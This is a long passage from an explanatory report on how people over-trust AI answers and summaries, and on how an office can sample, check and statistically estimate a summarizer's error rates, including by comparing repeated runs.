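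In ordinary use, people may have good reason to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, because the two may often go together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each car three times, from its photographs, from its written specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined judgement, and half the participants also saw the other two. To remove any link between agreement and accuracy, the researchers chose the cars so that the combined judgement was right 75% of the time, whether the other two agreed or conflicted.

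People still followed the advice more often when they could see that the separate judgements agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. Across all the cars, showing the separate judgements raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and acceptance of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. Participants' overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The advice was right three times in four. If people reacted the same way to advice that was right only half the time, showing the judgements would lower their accuracy by about half a point.

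Lee and colleagues found that disagreement did affect people, unlike in the car experiment. This is probably because their participants had to choose between complete answers, while participants in the car experiment always had a combined verdict and could leave the conflict for the system to resolve. In earlier studies that Mishra and colleagues review, people relied less on an AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, and unanimous panels of advisers led to over-reliance. These studies all suggest that people react to agreement in general without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

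### Explanations and sources

Most users see only one answer, so they judge it by what comes with it. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were right. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants did not learn whether any answer was correct.

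| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When there were no sources, participants wanted to ask one after 65% of wrong answers that had no explanation, but after only 28% of those that had one. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly.

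The benefit of sources is surprising given how few people opened them. Participants clicked on at least one source in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they already were. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so poor sources are unlikely to explain why people who opened one still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases.

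People opened sources much more often when a researcher was watching, doing so in 64% of cases in the study with 16 participants. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a sum about grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size. People reached the right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one in 11 cases, 7 of which involved checking sources.

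Most people in the main experiment did not open sources, and those who did spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. The claims handler, whose source is a whole medical file, also has less reason to be curious, because a summary in full paragraphs resembles an answer that already includes its explanation.

### Contradictions within one answer

Contradictions are among the few errors people can detect without opening the source. A participant in a study by Kim and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car. The participant asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer.

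The main experiment suggests that contradictions make people only somewhat more cautious. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

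The comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. They asked ChatGPT to justify wrong answers to 12 questions, and 3 of the explanations happened to contradict themselves. People may have found those three questions easier for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

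In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) solved the first of these problems by assigning contradictions at random. They showed 604 people answers to eight questions of the same kind, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers contained contradictions. In one response, people read that they could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities had banned diving there. Participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones. This effect is larger than in the earlier experiment, and differences between the questions cannot explain it.

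In this study, people who rejected a contradictory answer were as likely to be rejecting a right answer as a wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that whether an answer was right had no reliable effect on whether people agreed with it, but they did not test whether contradictions reduced agreement with right and wrong answers equally. A contradiction is still a good reason to check an answer more closely, though the error may be in a supporting detail rather than the main answer.

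Half of the consistent answers were wrong, yet people agreed with 85% of them, which is arguably the more worrying result. Contradictions were far more common than in normal use, and this may have made participants more alert.

A short introduction to the technology may make people slightly more sensitive to contradictions without making them doubt answers that look sound. Before the questions, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos had no significant effect on agreement overall, but people who had watched the machine version accepted 57% of contradictory answers and 87% of consistent ones.

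### A run of correct answers

In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed more failures when the automation had performed consistently. Researchers could easily design a similar experiment with summaries, giving some readers twenty sound summaries and others a mixture of sound and faulty ones, then showing everyone the same faulty summary to see who noticed the fault. None of the language model experiments described here did this, and in most of them participants never found out which answers were right.

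The nearest evidence comes from Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*. They studied learned dependency, which they define as habitual reliance on AI that repeated use reinforces, often at the expense of independent thinking. Their two experiments involved 338 business students and 563 online workers. Each participant saw hospital discharge instructions beside a version produced by GPT-4o. Participants were randomly shown either an accurate AI version or one with altered medical details, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Half of them saw key parts of the AI version in bold. They then rated their trust on a five-point scale. This task is closer to checking a summary than the quiz questions were, because participants had the original in front of them.

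People trusted the accurate versions more, but sometimes only slightly. In the second experiment, people with an average dependency score rated an accurate version 0.20 points higher than one with six altered details. This gap shrank by 0.46 points for each additional point on the dependency scale, which, taken literally, implies that it disappears for people who score less than half a point above average. In the first experiment, the gap shrank by 0.40 points for each additional point. Bold text made no significant difference in either experiment, even when it marked the altered details.

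These results fit the idea that good experiences with AI make people less critical, but they do not test it. Ahmed and colleagues randomised the text's accuracy and use of bold, but they measured dependency with a questionnaire, and no participant saw a run of correct outputs. People with high dependency scores may have had many good answers from AI, or they may just like the technology. Someone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements would also report high dependency and trust, and would rate accurate and altered texts alike. Very few participants gave the same response to every item, which is evidence against careless answering but not against general enthusiasm for AI. In the first experiment, the measures of trust and dependency overlapped so much that they may not have captured separate things. The second experiment's trust scale included the statement "AI tools are trustworthy",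 which is about AI in general rather than the text shown.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, almost all in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. About two thirds said they had encountered hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. Someone who already expected occasional errors may have had no reason to change their level of trust.

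One respondent put their trust at 90–95% because the answers were usually very good. Basing trust on past answers would be sensible if the person had checked them, but people can also call an answer good because it is clear and sounds right. About one in nine respondents said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One of them trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, and 70–80% when it had to be correct. Higher stakes are a sensible reason to check more carefully, but they do not change how likely the answer is to be right.

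Several respondents lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One was especially worried "because I had a lot of texts summarized" and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether. Those summaries had apparently not concerned this person before. Another respondent saw little risk in having ChatGPT shorten texts they had written themselves, and used only the parts they liked. This respondent could judge the result from memory, but a claims handler who receives someone else's ninety-page file cannot.

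## How to find where a summarizer's errors fall

To find out which documents a summarizer handles badly, someone has to compare summaries with the documents behind them. This is slow work, and an office that plans it poorly can spend days on it and learn only the average error rate. A sound plan has five steps:

1. List the kinds of document and reader that matter.
2. Draw a separate random sample of summaries for each kind.
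3. Split each source and its summary into single claims.
4. Mark each error by type and severity.
5. Report an error rate for each kind, with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.

The list comes first because later analysis can't make up for having too few documents of one kind in the sample. Making the list first also guards against false patterns. If an office sorts its results in twenty ways after the checking, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty, it should expect about one false alarm even if the tool is equally reliable on every kind of document. If someone notices afterwards that several faults involve handwritten reports, the office should check a new sample of handwritten reports before it concludes anything.

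The most useful categories for sorting errors are those a claims handler can recognise before reading the summary, such as long documents, medical files, scanned pages or letters in another language. Errors can also be sorted by intended reader. An office may want one summary of a surveyor's report for the claims handler and another, in plain language, for the policyholder, and the two can contain different errors. Readers' skill may also matter. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, describe an experiment in which people with good comprehension skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original.

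### How many summaries to check

Suppose the insurance office does not yet know its error rates and checks 100 summaries chosen at random. About 20 of them will cover long documents, although chance could easily make it 12 or 28. If 6 of the 20 are faulty, the estimated error rate for long documents is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.) If the office instead checks summaries of 100 long documents and finds 30 faulty, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%.

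These figures use the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples than the simplest textbook formula. For a share p of faulty summaries in a sample of n, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many summaries.

How precisely the office needs to know the error rate depends on the decision it has to make. With the reading times assumed earlier, reading a long document is worthwhile if its summary has more than a 25% chance of being faulty. An interval of 15% to 52% is too wide to show whether the rate is above 25%, and even 22% to 40% doesn't quite settle it. If the true rate is 30%, the office would need to check about 320 long documents to be reasonably sure that it is above 25%.

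| Sample | Faulty | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 long documents | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 100 long documents | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 100 short documents | 2 | 2% | 0.6% to 7% |

To find its average error rate, the office should weight the rates for long and short documents by their shares of the workload: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. Pooling its samples of 100 long and 100 short documents would give 32 faulty summaries out of 200, or 16%. That is about twice the real average, because long documents make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the workload.

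Checking 100 long documents takes 50 hours at 30 minutes each, while 100 short ones take 5 hours. The office could spread the work over several months, as long as it records which model version wrote each summary and starts a new count when the supplier changes the model.

A sample with no errors can also mislead. Suppose someone checks 50 summaries of letters in Polish and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 6%, the chance of finding none would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so a rate just under 6% is still plausible. After n summaries without an error, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need to check about 300 summaries and find no errors.

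### Splitting the texts and marking the errors

Readers who check a summary against its source by asking only whether it is accurate will miss errors. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results, on 3,611 health questions. A language model graded the answers against physician-written criteria. About 93% met a general criterion of containing no incorrect information. But for some questions, physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 28% of the overviews that passed the general check made such a claim.

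Splitting the source and the summary into single claims makes a checker look for specific errors. She looks up each of the summary's claims in the source, which exposes fabrications, distortions and overgeneralisations. She then looks for the source's important claims in the summary, which exposes omissions. Nobody can list every claim in a ninety-page medical file, so she should list what a handler needs, such as diagnoses, dates, earlier injuries and anything the doctors were unsure about. She should make this list before reading the summary, which might otherwise influence her view of what is important.

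A language model can do some of the splitting. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used one to divide AI Overviews into claims that each stated one fact and made sense on their own. Two people checked its work on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were badly formed, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six, so errors in those facts would not have been caught in the later check.

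Each error then needs a type and a severity. The insurance office already has a simple threshold for severity. It calls a summary faulty if an error could change what a reader does next. A finer scale helps when some errors do far more harm than others. The physicians' criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used can each add or subtract up to ten points. In their examples, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

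Written questions help different checkers mark summaries consistently. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, such as whether the summary leaves out words like "may" and "suggests" or presents a speculative idea as established fact. Quotations should have their own question, because a 2025 BBC study found that chatbots had altered or invented about one in eight quotations they attributed to BBC articles, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*.

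Checkers should also record whether the tool received all the relevant information. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) traced apparent dosing errors to medication data that the model had never been given, so changing the model would not fix the errors. The office also needs a rule for counting repeated mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 Nano made seven fabrications or distortions, but only four were distinct because it repeated some of them in answers to two related questions.

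### Differences by topic

Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches in the United States in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model compared 98,020 claims with the pages that each overview cited, and 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

The share of unsupported claims was 5% for health, 6% for politics, 8% for science, 23% for jobs and education, and 52% for climate. The climate figure is a poor measure of the overviews because many of those searches asked about the weather, and the forecasts on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. School closures caused a similar problem in jobs and education, where the rate falls to 12% when searches for live information are excluded. An office that finds a high error rate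 for one kind of document should likewise read the errors before blaming the summarizer.

The health figure comes from only 74 overviews, which averaged about 13 claims each. If unsupported claims fell at random, about 22% of overviews would have none (0.89¹³). In fact 42% had none, which suggests that errors cluster within overviews. The office should therefore base its confidence intervals on the number of summaries it checks, not the number of claims.

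### Lost qualifications in science and medicine

A model can look better than it is on topics where the sources contain few qualifications, because its summaries have few to lose. In their study of overgeneralisation, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 abstracts from medical journals and 100 from general science journals. They called a conclusion broad if it was in the present tense, recommended an action, or described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective". By this standard, 88 of the science abstracts already had a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones.

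With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo raised the number of broad conclusions from 108 to 141, and medical abstracts accounted for 30 of the 33 extra. This was largely because 80 medical abstracts had a narrower conclusion that could be broadened, compared with only 12 science abstracts. Relative to those numbers, the net increase was 30 in 80 (38%) for medicine and 3 in 12 (25%) for science, a difference that could easily be chance with so few science abstracts.

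Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues suggest in *Generics in science communication* that one cause may be that models interpret statements about whole categories more broadly than the writers intended, then write summaries to match.

Newer models still change how certain a statement sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences and used another model to judge whether the certainty had changed. When the models reported scientific findings in newspaper style, certainty changed in 46% of GPT-5.4's versions, 56% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 70% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. When they paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, the figures were 19%, 27% and 19%. Most of the changes to radiology sentences made them more certain, but GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain.

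In these tests, telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the original certainty reduced changes from 64% to 42% in news-style versions and from 51% to 40% in paraphrases, across five mostly smaller models. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally, so it was roughly right on average but still wrong in many individual sentences. Setting the temperature to 0 made the results worse, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at that setting. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so an office should test the setting on its own documents.

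The intended reader also matters when models summarize patients' records. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on 1,200 clinical texts: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. It tracked findings that came with phrases such as "possible", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of". The models either summarized the text for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient, with a plain prompt or with a guarded one that told them to preserve uncertainty and add no new diagnoses.

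| Task and prompt | Findings kept | Kept findings with original certainty | Kept findings stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for clinicians, plain | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for clinicians, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Version for patients, plain | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Version for patients, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The versions for patients were worse on nearly every measure, and patients are less able than clinicians to notice that "possible pneumonia" has become "pneumonia". The rates are approximate because a rule-based program identified the findings and phrases, and two reviewers judged about 82% of its work correct. The difference between the patients' and clinicians' versions is still a good reason to sample them separately.

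### Differences by length, position and language

Peters and Chin-Yee's results offer some evidence that longer sources make overgeneralisation worse. The study compared the odds of a broad conclusion in a model's summaries with the odds in the original texts. In ChatGPT-4o's summaries, the odds were about 9 times as high for abstracts and 24 times as high for full articles. For DeepSeek, the figures were about 3 and 41, but for GPT-4 Turbo the two were nearly equal. The articles were all clinical studies, while half of the abstracts came from other sciences, so length may not explain the whole difference.

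AI Overviews also did somewhat worse on long or complicated questions. Agnoli and colleagues found that cited pages supported 52% of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46% in answers to the most complex. Questions averaged 74 words when the Overview cited no sources and 41 words when it cited some.

An office can test whether errors depend on where a claim appears in the source document with little extra work. The checker notes the source page of each distorted or missing claim, and the office then compares the beginning, middle and end of its long documents. It should compare the share of important claims that went wrong in each part, rather than the number of errors, because a surveyor's report, for example, may put most of its important claims at the end.

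Results in one language may not carry over to another. Belem and colleagues tested only English and point out that languages differ in how they express doubt. An office that receives letters in Polish therefore needs a sample of Polish letters and a checker who reads Polish well enough to notice when a summary leaves out a word like "probably".

### Differences between groups of people

Comparing summaries about men with summaries about women can mislead, because men's and women's records differ in more than gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem by swapping the gender in the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Each person then had a male and a female version of the same record, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

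Google's Gemma focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language in summaries of men than in summaries of women, and it downplayed women's needs more often than men's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, which covered emotional tone, word frequency and themes. These measures do not count errors, however, so two summaries with the same tone could still omit different facts.

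Both models date from 2024. Newer tests have looked at medical decisions more than at summaries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits in which swapping a patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions about urgency in emergency care, depending on the model. These audits suggest that the problem persists, but they don't show how often a summary of a care record would change.

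An insurance office could run the same kind of test on its own files. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency decisions, created pairs by changing the patient's gender and first name while keeping the symptoms and medical history the same. It excluded cases such as pregnancy, where a swap would make no sense, and also changed the name or gender alone to separate their effects. Because two runs can differ by chance, the office should also summarize some unchanged files twice and count only differences beyond that level as evidence of bias.

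Age can matter in medical summaries because a treatment that is safe for adults may harm children. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models preserved details about age when they summarized medical studies. The models did worst on studies of adults, but they invented details more often for underrepresented groups. A single score for each age group would have hidden this difference in the kind of error.

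### Why studies report such different error rates

Two 2026 studies of the same Google product differ widely on how many of its health claims are supported. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims, whereas Agnoli and colleagues estimated 57%. Some of the gap arises because Xu and colleagues used trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used longer, harder questions from a medical benchmark. The studies also judged support differently, with Xu and colleagues accepting a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, and Agnoli and colleagues checking each statement against the pages cited for that statement.

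The checking software matters too. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model built to compare statements with sources, and it accepted only 47.1% of them. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders accepted 67 and HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 (76%, its sensitivity). It rejected 30 of the 33 that the coders rejected (91%, its specificity). A standard formula corrects for such errors:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

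This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, largely because people had coded only 100 statements, even though a model had checked more than 12,000. An office that uses a model to check summaries also needs a hand-checked sample, ideally one for each kind of document, because the model's error rate may vary between them.

A statement can be true even if its sources don't support it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times, covering 4,326 searches. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked sources did not support rose from 37% to 56%. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*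 (2026) reports Google's objection that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark full of errors. Agnoli and colleagues, who used physicians' criteria instead, also found that accuracy was unrelated to support.

In a summary of a single document, a statement that the document doesn't support is an error even if it is true. If a summary of a letter includes the claimant's correct date of birth when the letter never gave it, the handler will wrongly think that the letter confirms it. A summary can also faithfully repeat a false statement from its source, and the checker should attribute that error to the source rather than the summary.

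A summarizer's measured error rate can depend more on the denominator than on the model. Belem and colleagues tested smaller models on whole medical reports and found that certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of matched sentences. Du and colleagues found that about 40% of findings in clinical summaries had become definite. One reason for the difference is that Belem and colleagues included sentences that originally expressed no doubt, while Du and colleagues counted only findings that came with a phrase about certainty. Anyone reporting an error rate should therefore state what they counted and what they divided it by.

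Automatic checks of whether a summary's claims are supported miss omissions. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. Asking a model to judge completeness may not solve the problem. Ahmad and colleagues had a model score 103 patient summaries and found that most of its low completeness scores were for summaries that did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for reading research should report how much they have left out and how easily a reader can recover it.

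Human checkers also disagree. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of health answers, agreement among physicians was slightly lower than agreement between the physicians and a language model. An office should therefore have two people mark some of the same summaries, discuss the differences and write down a rule for each. If two experienced handlers still disagree about whether an old knee injury belongs in a summary, the office should report that disagreement instead of counting the tool's choice as an error.

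### How AI summaries compare with people's

A summarizer's error rate is more informative when compared with the rate for the people who would otherwise write the summaries. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each summarized the research on one question, and three AI models with a search tool wrote summaries on the same questions. Each specialist then scored the summaries for five other questions without knowing who had written them.

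| Score out of 10 | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant. But with only ten questions, the study could have missed a real advantage, and the gap in usefulness was close to significant (p = 0.057). The specialists ranked the human summary first in 26 of 50 cases and correctly identified it in 32. They valued details such as doses, as well as clinical judgement, which a count of errors would not capture.

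AI did better when compared with summaries written for the public. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, two raters scored the accuracy of 204 original lay summaries and of ChatGPT-4's versions. One rater gave the top score to 71% of the originals and 82% of the AI versions, and the other gave it to 62% and 79%. By contrast, Peters and Chin-Yee found that expert writers for a medical journal broadened conclusions far less than the models did. The two studies used different human writers and measures, so both results can be right.

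Ratings from satisfied users are weaker evidence. In a study by Ahmad and colleagues, clinicians at a London hospital rated cancer patient summaries on a five-point scale, and none gave either of the two lowest scores for accuracy or completeness. But their written comments mentioned missing information, ambiguous wording and data with unclear dates. The insurance office could learn more by mixing staff-written summaries into each sample and hiding who wrote each one. If experienced handlers also get 30% of the long documents wrong, replacing the summarizer with people would not solve the problem.

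## Whether agreement between repeated runs shows that a summary is right

Comparing repeated runs of a summarizer catches many errors that change from run to run but almost none that repeat. People often take a repeated answer as confirmation, and software can do this more thoroughly by running the summarizer several times and counting how often each claim appears. A reliable test of this kind would be very useful because it would not need the sources, and checking summaries against them takes a long time. In one 2026 test on financial summaries, however, a standard version of the method did no better than chance.

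### How agreement becomes a score

Suppose the insurance office wants to score each claim in the summary of a letter about a leak. It would take three steps:

1. Run the summarizer several more times on the same letter, with enough randomness for the outputs to differ.
2. Split the first summary into claims and look for each one in the reruns, matching by meaning. "The leak began on 3 March" and "water first escaped on 3 March" are the same claim.
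3. Count the support for each claim. If four of five reruns contain it, its support is 80%.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced an early form of this method in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, then generate 20 more versions of each. In the most accurate variant, ChatGPT judged whether each version supported each sentence of the original passage. A sentence's score was the average of these judgments, with 0 for a version that supported it and 1 for a version that did not. The idea is that a model with little information about a person will guess differently each time.

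The average scores for whole passages correlated well with people's ratings of their accuracy (0.78, where 1 is perfect). With only 4 reruns the correlation was 0.76, so the first few reruns provide most of the benefit. But the correlation rose to 0.86 when ChatGPT compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the reruns. A summarizer's source is always available, so comparing a summary with its source may well be a better use of computing time than comparing it with other summaries.

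Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement across a whole set of answers. Their software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose that seven of ten summaries date the leak to 3 March, two to 13 March and one to 3 May. The semantic entropy of the date is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten gave the same date and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they gave ten different ones.

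Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated different wordings as different answers.

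They said the method targets errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, which they call confabulations, and "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however someone phrases the question.) They also tested the models without the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors with them. A summarizer has its source, so its errors are probably more often misreadings than guesses, and a misreading may well recur across runs. Despite these limits, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows".

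### What full agreement is worth

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 90% of a summarizer's claims are right and that half of its errors are systematic. Right claims and systematic errors appear in all five reruns 80% of the time, but random errors do so only 1% of the time. For 10,000 claims, the numbers are:

| | All claims | In all five reruns | Missing from at least one |
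|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Systematic errors | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Random errors | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Share right | 90% | 94.7% | 75.2% |

Full agreement raises confidence in a claim only from 90% to about 94.7%. It removes nearly all the random errors, but 400 of the 405 remaining errors are systematic. Confidence would have reached about 99.9% if all the errors had been random, because only 10 would have remained, and it would have stayed at 90% if all had been systematic.

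More reruns would barely help, because even if they removed every random error, 9,000 correct claims would remain for every 500 systematic errors, again giving a confidence of 94.7%. If correct claims and systematic errors repeat equally often, the error rate among claims that every run agrees on is roughly the original error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are systematic.

An office can use errors its checkers have already found to estimate the share of errors that recur in every run, which agreement alone cannot show. It would run the summarizer five more times on each document where the checkers found an error and count how many of those errors appear every time.

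### How often errors repeat

As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but comparing repeated runs may also catch a smaller share of those errors, because more of them may be systematic. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's answer at temperature 0. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but they made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

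In three of these models and one from the company Mistral, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores for self-consistent errors follow largely from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of disagreement. Other methods, including one based on the model's internal activity, also did worse on these errors, and that result is more informative.

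Models also repeated most of their errors across runs in a test on summaries. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that researchers at the bank BNY wrote synthetic financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures, then ran models on each text ten times. In 99% of cases with a hallucination, the software grouped all ten outputs together as having the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting hallucinations, about the same as chance (0.5).

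Part of the problem may be that the software grouped outputs by overall similarity, which can hide a difference in one name or figure. A graded measure that preserved small differences reached 0.75 with GPT-5.4, so the reruns contained some useful information. But the same measure reached only 0.47 with the older GPT-4.1-mini, and the texts were deliberately confusing, so an office would need to test any such measure on its own documents.

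Agreement can also mean little when questions are hard. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of sets, and 48% of those answers were wrong, compared with an error rate of 52% across all sets. High agreement was a better sign of accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its error rate was 28% with high agreement and 42% overall.

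In a smaller test with 48 questions, the figures were 36% and 42% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 20% and 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most summaries are easier than these questions, so these error rates do not apply to summaries in general. The differences between models probably still matter, because agreement may not mean the same thing after an office changes models.

Some repeated errors disappear when the input changes. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, so some of its agreement had come from the options' positions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates errors that an equivalent phrasing can correct from errors that recur under every phrasing. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty and low semantic entropy even when they have the right information.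 Varying the instructions between runs might therefore expose some, but not all, of the errors that plain reruns repeat.

### Omissions that every run shares

Counting how many runs make each claim can't detect something that every run leaves out. Five summaries of an insurance policy could agree on every claim they make and all omit the flood exclusion. This is a large gap, since omissions may be more common than fabrications.

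Reruns can reveal an omission if at least one of them includes the missing point. Suppose the first summary omits the exclusion and each rerun independently has an 80% chance of doing the same. The chance that at least one of five reruns mentions it is then 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). However, software that only checks the first summary's claims against the reruns, as SelfCheckGPT does, will miss the omission. To detect it, the software must also look for claims that appear in the reruns but not in the first summary.

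If the summarizer always leaves out exclusions, or never receives the page that lists them, rerunning it won't reveal the omission. To find it, someone has to read the policy and work out what the summary should contain.

### Settings that make a model repeat itself

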